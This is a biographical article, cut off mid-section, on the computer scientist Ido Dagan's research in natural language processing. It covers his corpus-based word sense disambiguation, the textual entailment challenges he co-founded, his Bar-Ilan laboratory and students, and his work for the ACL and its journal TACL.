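# Ido Dagan: career and research in natural language processing

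## From the Technion to industry: choosing word meanings by statistics, 1986–2003

Ido Dagan is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where he founded the natural language processing (NLP) laboratory. NLP is the study and building of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. He and his colleagues introduced textual entailment, a task in which a system judges whether a typical reader of a text would infer a given statement from it. In 2010 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main international society for NLP research. *Ido Dagan*, a recent profile from the Austrian university IT:U, describes him as chair of his department and a visiting researcher at Google.

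Dagan's early work used corpora, which are large collections of texts from which researchers take statistics about language, such as how often a word occurs and which words appear near it. He used them for word sense disambiguation, which means deciding which of a word's meanings the writer intends in a given sentence. For example, "bank" has to do with money when it appears near "account" or "investment", and with a river when it appears near "swim" or "boat". People make this choice without noticing it, as Dagan (1991) pointed out in *Lexical Disambiguation*, but a program needs evidence. Grammar often provides none, since both meanings of "bank" are nouns and behave alike in a sentence. Hand-written knowledge about the world would help, but somebody would have to write an enormous amount of it to cover unrestricted text. Ide and Véronis (1998) described word sense disambiguation as one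 of the problems that researchers most often named as important in NLP.

### The Technion and IBM

Dagan studied computer science at the Technion in Haifa. According to his profile at Bar-Ilan University, he finished his first degree in September 1986, began doctoral research the next month and received his doctorate in September 1992. The first degree is listed as a B.Sc. in the profile but as a B.A. on Dagan's own Bar-Ilan page, though the dates that appear on both agree. He did his doctoral research in collaboration with IBM's scientific centre in Haifa, where he was a research fellow in 1991.

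Alon Itai of the Technion co-wrote the main papers from this period with Dagan. Ulrike Schwall, of IBM's centre in Heidelberg, joined them for the first version of the method and prepared its German examples. The method needed a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and the team used one by McCord, an IBM researcher.

### Counting in the other language

The direct way to teach a program which neighbouring words go with which meaning of a Hebrew word is to label every occurrence of the word in a Hebrew corpus by hand. But useful statistics on word combinations need tens of millions of words, which is too much text to label. *Two Languages Are More Informative Than One* (Dagan, Itai and Schwall, 1991) avoided the labelling by using English text. Languages divide up meanings differently, so a Hebrew word with several meanings usually corresponds to several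 different English words. Ordinary unlabelled English text therefore contains evidence of which neighbouring words go with each meaning.

Their opening example was a newspaper sentence about an issue that kept two countries from signing a peace treaty. The Hebrew verb *lahtom* can mean sign, seal, finish or close, and the noun *hoze* can mean "contract" or "treaty". A program that always picks the most common English word gets both wrong and produces "closing a peace contract". In 150 million words of English, "close" occurred 38,291 times and "sign" 28,674, while "contract" occurred 30,757 times and "treaty" 7,331. Counts of word combinations support the correct translations. The parsed part of the corpus had 49 cases of "peace treaty" and none of "peace contract". It also had 79 cases of signing a treaty, and no other candidate verb took "treaty" as its object more than twice.

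The English corpus does not have to be a translation of Hebrew texts. In a footnote to *Word Sense Disambiguation Using a Second Language Monolingual Corpus* (1994), Dagan and Itai complained that several authors had cited the earlier paper as if it needed parallel texts. *Corpus-Based Word Sense Disambiguation* (1998) still classed the method under bilingual corpora, though it added that the two sets of texts need not be translations of each other.

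The second example in the 1994 article is a newspaper sentence saying that diplomats believe a politician's joining increases the chances of achieving progress in the talks. Three of its Hebrew words have three possible English translations each: increase, enlarge or magnify; progress, advance or advancement; talk, conversation or call. The program first finds every pair of grammatically related words that includes an ambiguous word. It then looks up the possible translations in a bilingual dictionary, forms all the possible English pairs, and counts how often each pair occurs in the parsed English corpus.

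| Relation in the Hebrew sentence | English candidates and their counts |
|---|---|
| "joining" as subject of "increase" | 0 for all three verbs |
| "chance" as object of "increase" | increase chance 20, enlarge chance 0, magnify chance 0 |
| "progress" as object of "achieve" | achieve progress 29, achieve advance 5, achieve advancement 1 |
| "progress" followed by "in talks" | progress in talk 7, advance in talk 2, advance in call 2, six others 0 |

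Raw counts are risky when they are small, so the program applies a test before it decides anything. With n₁ as the largest count for a relation and n₂ as the runner-up, it computes

B = ln(n₁/n₂) − Z · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The logarithm measures how far the leader is ahead, and the square root is a penalty that shrinks as the counts grow. Z sets the confidence level. At the article's value of 1.282, one can be 90% sure that the true log ratio is above B. Counts of 30 and 10 give a B of about 0.63, while counts of 3 and 1, which have the same ratio, give about −0.38. The program picks the leader only if B exceeds 0.2. If a count is zero, it adds 0.5 to both.

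The program then starts with the safest relation, "increase chance", which has the highest B, 1.879. It chooses "increase" and eliminates "enlarge" and "magnify" from the other relations. This also settles the relation with "joining", for which the corpus had no evidence. "Achieve progress" comes next, with a B of 1.137. Choosing "progress" removes every candidate with "advance" or "advancement" from the last relation, so the count for the runner-up to "progress in talk" falls from 2 to 0. This raises B for that relation from about 0.22, barely above the threshold, to 0.836.

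The program sometimes made no choice. In a sentence about a man who stood at the "head" or the "top" of a coalition, the counts were 10 and 5. Despite this two-to-one lead, B was −0.009, too low for the program to select a word.

### The Hebrew and German tests

Each result therefore has two figures, the share of ambiguous words for which the program made a choice and the share of those choices that were right. Dagan and Itai took ten random paragraphs from foreign news in the Israeli press and compared them with paragraphs on any topic from the German press. Their English text came from the Washington Post, the Associated Press and the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. They could use only about 25 million words of it, because they skipped sentences longer than 25 words and the parser failed on 35% of the rest. The table also includes a follow-up by Dagan, Marcus and Markovitch (1993)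 on a Hebrew book about computers, with unparsed messages from internet newsgroups as the English corpus.

| Test | Ambiguous words | Decided | Correct, of those decided | Always choosing the commonest word, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew foreign news | 103 | 70 (68%) | 64 (91%) | 63% |
| German press | 54 | 27 (50%) | 21 (78%) | 56% |
| Hebrew computer book | 269 | 173 (64%) | 148 (86%) | 71% |

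In the 1991 version, the program chose a meaning for 70% of the Hebrew words and 59% of the German ones. Of those choices, 92% were correct for Hebrew and 75% for German. The journal article set a stricter threshold, which slightly raised accuracy on the German words but left more of them undecided. Dagan and Itai attributed the weaker German results to the range of topics in the German paragraphs, which the English corpus hardly covered.

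The samples were small, so the 91% is uncertain. The article calculated, with 95% confidence, that the true figure for this kind of text was at least 86%. The test was also easier than real translation. The team had no Hebrew parser, so a professional translator rendered the sentences literally into English and the program analysed that. A complete system would make parsing mistakes of its own. It also could not leave a third of the difficult words untranslated, as the method did. Measured against all 103 Hebrew words, the method got 62% right. *Using a Probabilistic Class-Based Lexicon for Lexical Ambiguity Resolution* listed this figure alongside the 91% when it compared methods in 2000. Still, the gain over always choosing the most common word is hard to attribute to chance, because on the Hebrew news the method corrected 22 of that rule's mistakes and introduced 2 new ones.

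One mistake involved a phrase about putting an end to the "state" of war, where the Hebrew noun could also mean "position". "War" gave weak evidence for "state", with 13 cases against 2, but "put" and "position" occurred together 320 times, mostly in the phrase "put in a position", so the method chose "position". In another sentence, a small prospect, meaning a slim chance, became a "young prospect" because the corpus included sports pages. The third mistake was choosing "immigration" instead of "emigration" in a sentence about a Soviet law. Hebrew has one word for both, and North American newspapers write far more about immigration. A reader would infer that a Soviet law on Soviet citizens' passports is about leaving the country, but this inference can't be made by counting neighbouring words.

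In 1991, Dagan concluded from about a hundred Hebrew examples that a word's immediate context, especially the words grammatically related to it, nearly always determines its meaning. The evidence was modest and the claim covered only foreign news, but it set the direction of the next few years' work. If context determines meaning, the remaining problem is that the relevant words may never appear together in the corpus.

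### Estimating pairs that the corpus lacks

Missing data caused nearly all the undecided cases in the Hebrew and German tests. For example, one phrase meant "investigator of corruption" but could also be translated as "researcher of corruption", and the parsed corpus contained neither.

Dagan worked on this problem as a member of technical staff at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey from 1992 to 1994. The problem extends well beyond translation. For example, a speech recognizer chooses between "eat a peach" and "eat a beach", which sound almost the same, by comparing how probable the two strings of words are. Even very large corpora leave many word sequences unseen. In *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, Dagan, Lee and Pereira cite an IBM study of almost 366 million English words, which found that 14.7% of the three-word sequences in any new text would be missing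 from the corpus.

The standard remedy in the early 1990s was the back-off model of Katz (1987). It reserves some probability for unseen pairs and divides it among them according to how common the second word alone is. If "beach" is more common than "peach", the model gives "beach" the higher probability after any word that hasn't been seen before either one, even if that word is "eat".

Dagan instead used evidence from similar words. If a corpus never pairs "eat" with "peach", but pairs "peach" with several verbs that otherwise take much the same objects as "eat", those verbs are evidence that "eat a peach" is a reasonable thing to say. Dagan worked on an early form of this idea with Marcus and Markovitch in 1993. Dagan and Itai reported that it increased by 15% the share of words that the translation method could decide, with only a slight loss of accuracy. It could rank unseen pairs but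 gave no probabilities, so a speech recognizer could not combine it with its other estimates.

Dagan, Pereira and Lee (1994), in *Similarity-Based Estimation of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, supplied the probabilities. For a first word w₁ and a second word w₂ that never follows it in the corpus, their estimate is a weighted average:

P(w₂ | w₁) ≈ Σ W(w₁′, w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁′) / Σ W(w₁′, w₁)

Both sums run over the words w₁′ that most resemble w₁. Each of these neighbours contributes its own probability of having w₂ next, and closer neighbours count for more. The weight W is 10 to the power −βD, where D measures how different the two words are:

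D = Σ P(w₂ | w₁) · log [ P(w₂ | w₁) / P(w₂ | w₁′) ]

The sum runs over all the words w₂ that could follow. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the same words follow w₁ and w₁′ with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β controls how fast a neighbour's influence falls as D increases. The method measures similarity from the corpus alone, without a dictionary or thesaurus. The best setting used up to 60 neighbours and gave a weight of 85% to the averaged estimate and 15% to the plain frequency of w₂. Using 30 neighbours worked almost as well.

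The test used 40.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal for the counts and a separate sample of 18,000 words for scoring. The score was perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The new estimate cut perplexity by 20% on unseen pairs, but these made up only 10.6% of the sample, and the overall improvement was 2.4%, from 237.4 to 231.7. In the speech test, Dagan and colleagues found 96 words on which the new model and the old back-off model disagreed and one of them was right. The new model was right in 64 cases and the old one in 32. For example, the new model chose "he whispers to an aide" where the old one chose "he whispers to made a". The recognizer's overall error rate fell only from 21.4% to 20.9%, since most of its errors had other causes.

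A later experiment, published in full in 1999, tested models only on verb-noun pairs absent from the training data. Dagan, Lee and Pereira joined verbs of nearly equal frequency into artificial ambiguous words, such as "make/take", and each model had to choose the verb that belonged with a given noun. The original text showed the correct verb, as in "make plans" or "take action", so the test needed no manual labelling. The back-off model scored about 49%, no better than chance, because it used only verb frequency, which the experiment had evened out. All the similarity-based models did almost 40% better. The researchers acknowledge that artificial words are a cleaner problem than real ambiguity, and the result is better evidence about estimating rare combinations than about telling the meanings of "bank" apart.

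Builders of language models often discarded word pairs that occurred only once, to save space. In the same experiment, Dagan and colleagues found that this did no visible harm to the back-off model but made the similarity-based models noticeably worse. Most verbs in the data occurred with ten nouns or fewer, so a few pairs that occurred only once could determine which words the models treated as similar.

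### Tools, and the move into business

Dagan also worked on reducing the human labour that language technology requires. At AT&T he and Kenneth Church built Termight, a tool for translators of technical documents. It listed likely technical terms, found candidate translations in existing texts in both languages, and let the translator accept or reject them. With Shlomo Argamon, who then published as Sean Engelson, he worked on reducing the need for hand-labelled examples, which Dagan and Itai had called the most critical obstacle to sense disambiguation. Dagan and Argamon's method, committee-based sampling, takes several versions of a model, each consistent with the examples labelled so far, and runs them on a new sentence. A person labels the sentence only if the versions disagree, since the model would probably learn little from a sentence they agree on. In tests on marking words as nouns,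 verbs and so on, the method reached a given accuracy with fewer labelled examples than labelling the text in order required.

Dagan moved to Bar-Ilan University's computer science department in 1994 and left for industry in 1998. He co-founded FocusEngine, a start-up in text categorization, the automatic sorting of documents by topic, and was its chief technology officer. LingoMotors, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, bought FocusEngine, and Dagan became LingoMotors' vice president of technology. His Bar-Ilan profile lists the two posts together as 1998 to 2003 and gives no date for the purchase.

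LingoMotors had earlier traded as Lexeme, according to a job advertisement by Shulman (2001) in *Jobs*. The purchase fitted its business. According to the IT History Society, its products included TurboCat, a suite for organizing and retrieving documents; software for building systems of categories; and TurboSearch, a search tool that added natural language features. The Society does not say how much of FocusEngine's technology went into them.

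Dagan kept some ties to academic life during his years in industry. His page at Bar-Ilan University lists former students who completed master's degrees in 1998, 1999, 2001 and 2002. He returned to the department in 2003.

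## Textual entailment: one test for many language tasks

Dagan's early research dealt with words that have several meanings. His next major subject was the reverse problem, that people can express one meaning in many ways. Suppose someone asks a program who painted "The Scream", and the best passage it finds is a news report that "The Scream" by Edvard Munch has turned up after its theft from an Oslo museum. The report doesn't state outright that Munch painted the picture, but any reader would infer it, and the program has to make the same inference to answer the question.

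Other language programs need the same ability. Information extraction programs collect facts of one kind, such as who killed whom, and must recognize a killing however the writer describes it. A program that summarizes several articles should drop a sentence if the rest of the summary already implies it. In the early 2000s, researchers in each area tended to build their own methods and judge them by how much the finished application improved. In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (2006), Dagan, Glickman and Magnini argued that this made the methods hard to compare, and that researchers in one area might never hear of useful work in another. Researchers who studied grammar already had common tasks, such as parsing, that did not depend on any application.

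At a workshop in Grenoble in January 2004, Dagan and his Bar-Ilan colleague Oren Glickman presented *Probabilistic textual entailment*, which proposed a common task for programs that deal with meaning. A program receives a text, usually a sentence or two, and a shorter statement called the hypothesis, and decides whether the text entails the hypothesis. Question answering, for example, becomes a search for texts that entail the proposed answer. A few researchers, including Monz and de Rijke in 2001, had already suggested testing programs on entailment. Dagan and colleagues wanted a single task that would serve all language applications, and eventually general entailment "engines" that any application could use.

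### What counts as entailment

In formal semantics, a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible circumstance in which the text is true. Dagan and colleagues required only that a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use common knowledge, such as the fact that companies have chief executives. The relation is directional. For example, "guerrillas killed a peasant" entails "guerrillas killed a civilian", but not the other way round.

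Four pairs from the first competition, slightly shortened here, show where the two standards agree and where they differ.

| Text | Hypothesis | Certain by strict logic? | Official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTunes has seen strong sales in Europe | Strong sales for iTunes in Europe | Yes | True |
| Time Warner is the largest media and Internet company in the world | Time Warner is the largest company in the world | No | False |
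| A shootout in May 1993 killed a cardinal | The cardinal died in 1993 | No | True |
| Yemen is an Arab, Islamic and independent state | Yemen's national language is Arabic | No | True |

Hardly anyone would take the sentence about the cardinal to mean that he was wounded in 1993 and died of it in 1994, though that is possible. The Yemen pair is more disputable, because accepting it requires some knowledge of Arab states and their language, and a reader who has that knowledge may already know the answer without the text. The organizers recognized this problem. They wrote that a judge should not assume the fact in question, though the same fact might be fair background for inferring "speaks Arabic" from "grew up in Yemen".

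Under strict logic, some pairs also count as entailment that no reader would accept. A self-contradictory text entails every statement, and a set of axioms entails all its theorems, including those nobody has proved yet. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) used such cases in *Defining Textual Entailment* to argue that logical implication cannot define textual entailment, even leaving aside the task's looser standard of certainty.

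Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, gave a mathematical version. A text t entails a hypothesis h if

P(h is true | t) > P(h is true)

A text meets this condition if it makes the hypothesis more probable. For example, "John was born in France" makes it much more likely that John speaks French, though it does not guarantee it. Any increase is enough, however small, so Glickman and Dagan added that applications would normally also need the probability of the hypothesis given the text to be high.

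That probability depends on somebody having written the text, not just on the text being true. Most people whose father was born in Italy were born there too, but writers seldom mention a father's Italian birth unless the child was born somewhere else. So "His father was born in Italy" does not entail "He was born in Italy", and a web search for the first sentence seemed to confirm this.

Their first program relied on counts of words that occur together, as Dagan's work in the 1990s had. It estimated the probability as

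P(h is true | t) ≈ Π max n(u, v) / n(v)

Here n(v) is the number of documents that contain the word v, and n(u, v) is the number that contain both u and v. For each word u in the hypothesis, the program finds the word v in the text that best predicts it, then multiplies the results. If 1,000 documents contained "France" and 400 of those also contained "French", "France" would support "French" with a value of 0.4.

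Glickman and Dagan tested this on Reuters news with 50 hypotheses, leaving out paragraphs that contained all of a hypothesis's words. Judges read the 20 paragraphs that each method ranked highest. On average, 64.7% of the program's choices entailed the hypothesis, compared with 56.8% for a measure of shared words and 46.4% with no ranking. Many errors came from ignoring how words relate to each other. For example, a text can mention Chrysler, stock and a rise without reporting that Chrysler stock rose.

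### The first challenge

Dagan and Glickman organized the first Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge with Bernardo Magnini of ITC-irst, a research institute in Trento. PASCAL, a research network funded by the European Union, sponsored the challenge. The call for participation, *Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) Challenge* (2004), scheduled the release of the test pairs for December 2004 and gave teams two months to send in results. The teams met in Southampton in April 2005.

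Annotators collected the pairs in seven ways, each modelled on an application. For question answering, they paired a passage found by an existing program with a statement made from the question and the proposed answer. For machine translation, they paired a program's translation with a human one. They also applied rules from programs that look for paraphrases. Using the rule that "X was found in Y" implies "Y contains X", they turned a sentence about a girl found in Drummondville into "Drummondville contains the girl" and labelled the pair False.

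The person who made each pair labelled it first, and a second judge then labelled it without seeing where it came from. The two agreed on about 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.6 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Dagan and colleagues discarded the other 20%, and one organizer removed a further 13% that looked controversial. This left 567 pairs for developing programs and 800 for testing them, with each set half True and half False.

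Three of the competing teams later labelled some or all of the pairs themselves and matched the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. A third of the original pairs had already been removed, so this agreement shows that the remaining pairs were clear, not that people usually agree about entailment.

Sixteen teams entered programs, and a group from Microsoft analysed the test pairs by hand. Accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%. Guessing would give 50%, and a program needed more than 53.5% to beat chance at the 5% significance level. Among programs that answered all 800 pairs, Glickman and Dagan's word-count program tied for first with one from the MITRE Corporation, at 58.6%. Another program answered only 19% of the pairs and got 70% of those right. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) lists every result.

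The more complex programs did little better than simple ones. A program outside the competition, which only measured how many words the text and hypothesis shared, scored 56.8% in the workshop paper and 58% in the version published a year later. Six of the competing programs used logical inference, yet some of the best scores came from programs that compared only words. The Microsoft group estimated that perfect grammatical analysis would settle 37% of the pairs, or 49% with a thesaurus, and that the rest would need other knowledge or reasoning.

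Overall scores also hid large differences between the seven types of pair. Some programs reached 87% on pairs taken from news articles about the same event, where two similar sentences usually do mean the same thing. For some programs, this group alone raised the overall score above chance. Several programs found only 10% to 30% of the real entailments and earned their points by correctly answering False. Dagan and colleagues cautioned that the scores would not carry over directly to applications, since annotators had chosen the pairs and fixed the balance of True and False.

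### Later rounds

Dagan also helped organize the next rounds. In *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues reported 23 submissions in 2006. They took most of the pairs from the output of working programs to make them more realistic. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) added some longer texts and counted 26 participants. The best accuracy rose to about 75% in the second round and 80% in the third, both achieved by Language Computer Corporation, a Texas company.

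The third round also had a pilot task that split the label False in two. In the first challenge, False covered both hypotheses that the text contradicted and hypotheses that it left open. For example, "Bush returned to the White House" counts against "Bush left the White House", while a sentence about a ceremony in Washington about the Normandy landings gives no reason to think that Washington is in Normandy. Participants at the Southampton workshop had asked for a third label. The fourth and fifth rounds made contradiction part of the challenge, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019).

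The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted the challenge from the fourth round, in 2008, and Hoa Dang of the institute joined the organizers. By the seventh round, programs looked for entailment in a real collection of documents instead of isolated pairs, which was closer to real use. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, presents this main task as a step towards summaries for people who have already read the earlier news. Thirteen teams took part in it. A separate task was to check facts that information extraction programs had produced.

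Dagan's ambitions for the idea had grown by then. In a talk around the time of the third round, *Textual entailment as a framework for applied semantics*, he suggested that entailment could become a comprehensive framework for research on meaning in applications, as well as a way to score programs.

### The argument over the definition

In 2005, within months of the first challenge, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected that the task mixed different kinds of inference. Some conclusions follow from the meaning of the words and the grammar, some from what a writer implies without stating, and some from general knowledge of the world. They wanted the test to include more pairs built around identifiable patterns of linguistic inference. When a program fails on a mixed test, its score does not show whether it lacked knowledge of grammar or of facts about the world, such as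 geography.

Glickman and Dagan had deliberately drawn no line between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world. Inferring "kill" from "murder" takes knowledge of English, while inferring "lives in France" from "lives in Paris" takes knowledge of the world. They wrote that applications need both and that it was unclear where to draw the border between them. The guidelines for the second round, which *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces, followed the same approach. One pair required knowing that a country's president is also a citizen of that country.

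Christopher Manning of Stanford replied to Zaenen and colleagues in 2006, defending the judgement of ordinary readers as the standard. Someone searching for whether cell phones affect male fertility wants to find an article reporting that mobile phones can lower a man's sperm count. The query and the article share only the word "phones", and the searcher does not care which kind of inference connects them. This is a good reason to keep world knowledge in the task, but it does not address the complaint about diagnosis, because a test can include every kind of inference and still label each pair with the kind it needs.

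Korman and colleagues, who approached the definition from philosophy, counted its use of background knowledge as a strength. They also approved of how it handles what a sentence suggests but does not logically imply, as when "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died. But they objected to its reliance on whatever readers happen to infer. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" will infer that they are reading something, and someone who reads a badly garbled English sentence will infer that its writer is not a native speaker, but neither conclusion follows from what the sentence asserts.

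Under their revised definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what the hypothesis asserts from what the text asserts. The old definition depended on what people would actually conclude. Few annotators would have labelled the lion pair True under the old wording, so the change probably matters more for writing clear instructions than for the scores of existing programs.

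### From RTE to natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) gradually became the usual name for the task in the 2010s. Bill MacCartney had used the term as the title of his Stanford dissertation, *Natural Language Inference* (2009), which Manning supervised. In 2015 Manning and other researchers, led by Samuel Bowman, released the Stanford NLI corpus, which has about 570,000 pairs, over 400 times as many as the first challenge. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene (labelled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). In 2018 Adina Williams and colleagues added MultiNLI, with about 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing.

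The larger collections made it possible to train neural networks on the task, but the people who wrote the sentences left clues to the answers. Workers who needed a false sentence often used a word such as "nobody" or "never". In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone, without the captions and other source texts. It labeled about 67% of the Stanford pairs and 53% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly, while guessing would get about a third right. A high score on these collections is therefore weak evidence that a program has compared the two sentences. The first challenge had a smaller flaw of this sort, which some competing teams noticed. When the text and hypothesis shared nearly all their words, the answer was more often False.

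In 2005, Dagan and colleagues had discarded the pairs on which judges disagreed. But Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreements about entailment often persist even when more people judge a pair or the judges see more of the surrounding text, so there is often no single correct label. Participants in Southampton had already suggested a richer set of labels, partly so that the discarded pairs could be restored.

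By the end of 2019, programs were nearly as accurate as people on the original challenges. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests released that year, included pairs from four of the RTE rounds. People labelled 93.6% of them correctly, and Google's T5 model 92.5%. Researchers now use entailment models to check whether machine-written text follows from its sources.

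## The Bar-Ilan laboratory, its students and the ACL posts

Dagan had supervised eight master's graduates and no doctoral graduates by the time he returned to Bar-Ilan in 2003. The NLP laboratory he founded there grew quickly. According to the student list on his Bar-Ilan University page, three doctoral and four master's students finished in 2006. The list, which stops around 2020, has 16 doctorates dated 2005 to 2019 and eight doctoral students with no date. Twenty-seven people finished master's degrees with Dagan between 2005 and 2020, and nine of them went on to doctoral research with him. Some of these students took their degrees at other universities, with Dagan as an outside or joint supervisor.

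Yoav Goldberg was publishing from Bar-Ilan by 2014, and by 2019 he and Dagan led the laboratory together. Goldberg studies which neural network designs suit language and how networks produce their output. He also builds basic tools that researchers such as Dagan use. Reut Tsarfaty, who had headed an NLP laboratory at the Open University of Israel, became the third leader. Bar-Ilan University's *Natural Language Processing Lab (NLP)*, last updated in January 2023, lists all three.

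Tsarfaty works on Hebrew, in which a single written word can express what takes several words in English. For example, *uvabayit* means "and in the house". Bar-Ilan University's *President's Report 2022* (2022) describes the circular problem this creates, in which a program must interpret the sentence to analyse a word but must also analyse the word to interpret the sentence. Dagan had encountered the shortage of Hebrew tools in 1991, when a translator had to do the work of a parser because none was available for Hebrew.

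Claims about the group's standing come mostly from the university. Bar-Ilan University's *The Data Science Institute* (2024) reports more than 40 research students in NLP and places Bar-Ilan third in Europe, without naming the ranking. The university's *Who Will Invent and Build the Next Generation of AI Systems?* cites CSRankings, which ranks Bar-Ilan first in Israel in NLP for 1986 to 2026. CSRankings counts papers at selected conferences, so it measures output more than influence. It also credits all of a professor's papers to the current employer, so Bar-Ilan gets credit for papers Dagan wrote at AT&T.

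### Former students

Several of the early doctorates dealt with the knowledge an entailment program needs. Oren Glickman's 2006 doctorate was on textual entailment itself, and Maayan Zhitomirsky-Geffet's, finished the same year, was on entailment between single words. Knowing only that "poodle" and "dog" are similar isn't enough to tell which one entails the other. Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Dagan proposed inferring the direction from how the words' contexts overlap. Most contexts typical of "poodle" should also occur with "dog", but many contexts of "dog" won't occur with "poodle". Zhitomirsky-Geffet now teaches at Bar-Ilan, according to the staff list in Bar-Ilan University's *Department of Information Science*.

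Idan Szpektor collected entailment rules for whole phrases from the web for his master's thesis and then his doctorate, which he finished in 2009. His program starts with a phrase such as "X prevents Y" and finds pairs of terms that fill it, such as "aspirin" and "heart attack". It then searches for other phrases that join the same pairs, such as "X reduces the risk of Y". Szpektor lists his present post in *Idan Szpektor* as principal research scientist and manager at Google Research.

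Rules that a program collects one at a time can contradict each other. Suppose it accepts that "X bought Y" entails "X acquired Y", and that "X acquired Y" entails "X owned Y", but rejects the step from "bought" to "owned". At least one of those decisions must be wrong. Jonathan Berant, who finished in 2012, wrote programs that choose a whole network of rules at once. They score each possible rule on the evidence for it, then look for the highest-scoring network without such contradictions. In 2010, Berant, Dagan and Jacob Goldberger, an engineering professor at Bar-Ilan, reported results more than 10% better than simpler methods achieved. Tel Aviv University's *Faculty Members* listed Berant as a professor of computer science in June 2026.

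Later students worked with neural networks. Vered Shwartz (2019) studied how a program can recognize the relation between two words. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan combined two kinds of evidence that a poodle is a kind of dog: phrases that link the words, such as "dogs such as poodles", and the contexts in which each word appears separately. Omer Levy (2016) had found that many programs using only the separate contexts had merely learned that words like "animal" are often the right answer, and made little use of the other word. Researchers later found a similar flaw in the large entailment collections.

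Gabriel Stanovsky (2018) worked on open information extraction, which turns sentences into short statements of who did what without a fixed list of relations. All three later took faculty posts, Levy at Tel Aviv University, Stanovsky at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Shwartz at the University of British Columbia.

### The ACL and a new kind of journal

Dagan was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2010 and served on its executive committee from 2008 to 2011. As president, he presented the association's lifetime achievement award to Bill Woods, who had built a system that answered English questions about the Apollo 11 moon rocks. In *Bill Woods receives the 2010 ACL Lifetime Achievement Award*, Dagan (2010) distinguished people who work out what the solution to a problem is from people who build something that solves it. He placed Woods in the second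 group but said Woods had also developed theories that gave his systems a scientific basis.

Dagan's most lasting work for the ACL was on a journal. NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and accept or reject a paper in a single round. If reviewers find a fault that authors could fix in a month, the paper may have to wait for the next conference. Journals let authors revise, but they usually take longer, and authors did not normally present journal articles at the main annual meeting.

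The *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) combined the two. *Launch of Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics (TACL)*, by Collins and Lin, describes a journal with conference-length papers, fast reviewing and a deadline on the first day of every month. An editor could tell authors to revise and resubmit a paper, and authors could also present accepted papers at the ACL's main conference.

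The ACL's executive committee announced its decision to create TACL at the association's business meeting in Portland in 2011. As past president, Dagan then announced the launch on the committee's behalf in *New ACL journal Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics (TACL)* and named Michael Collins and Dekang Lin as the first editors. According to ACL's *2012Q1 Reports* (2012), the editors held phone meetings from September 2011 to work out the budget and the rules for reviewing, resubmission and anonymity. They revised the proposal once for a steering committee and once for the executive committee, which approved it in early December. They then had to recruit 25 action editors, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, and set up a website and submission system. TACL took its first submissions on 1 May 2012.

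According to his biographies, Dagan led the founding of the journal. This is consistent with the ACL's report, since the decision to start a journal came before the editors' detailed plan, but Collins and Lin designed much of how it worked.

In November 2013 the ACL named Dagan a Fellow, along with Lin, Candace Sidner and David Yarowsky. It cited him for starting and developing textual entailment, contributing to lexical semantics (the study of word meaning), and leading the creation of TACL.

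### A fairer comparison of word embeddings

In 2015, TACL published one of the laboratory's best-known papers, *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, by Levy, Goldberg and Dagan. A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that stands for a word. A program learns the numbers from a corpus, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Embeddings became popular after Google researchers released the program word2vec in 2013. It learns embeddings by distinguishing a word's real neighbours in the text from words drawn at random.

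The older approach, which Dagan had used in the 1990s, was to count how often words appear near each other. A program makes a table with a row for each word and a column for each possible neighbour, and fills each cell with a measure of how strongly the two words are associated. In 2014 Marco Baroni and colleagues compared this approach with learned embeddings and found that the embeddings did better on nearly every test.

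Levy, Goldberg and Dagan suspected that the comparison was uneven. The word2vec program included small design choices that had little to do with neural networks, and nobody had given the counting methods the same advantages. For example, word2vec gave nearby words more weight than distant ones and skipped many occurrences of very common words.

The researchers therefore trained four methods on the same text, about 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Two were counting methods, a plain table and a version compressed by singular value decomposition (SVD). The other two were word2vec and GloVe, a rival embedding method from Stanford. All four used the same vocabulary and were tested with two, five or ten neighbouring words on each side. All but the plain table represented each word with 500 numbers. Where a design choice from one method made sense for another, the researchers tried it there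 too.

One of these choices shows how a setting could move between methods. The counting table measured association by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all word-neighbour pairs that consist of the word w and the neighbour c, while P(w) is the share with w as the word and P(c) the share with c as the neighbour. PMI is zero if w and c occur together as often as expected by chance, and the table replaces negative values with zero. PMI is known to exaggerate associations with very rare neighbours, because P(c) is then so small that a single chance co-occurrence can produce a high value.

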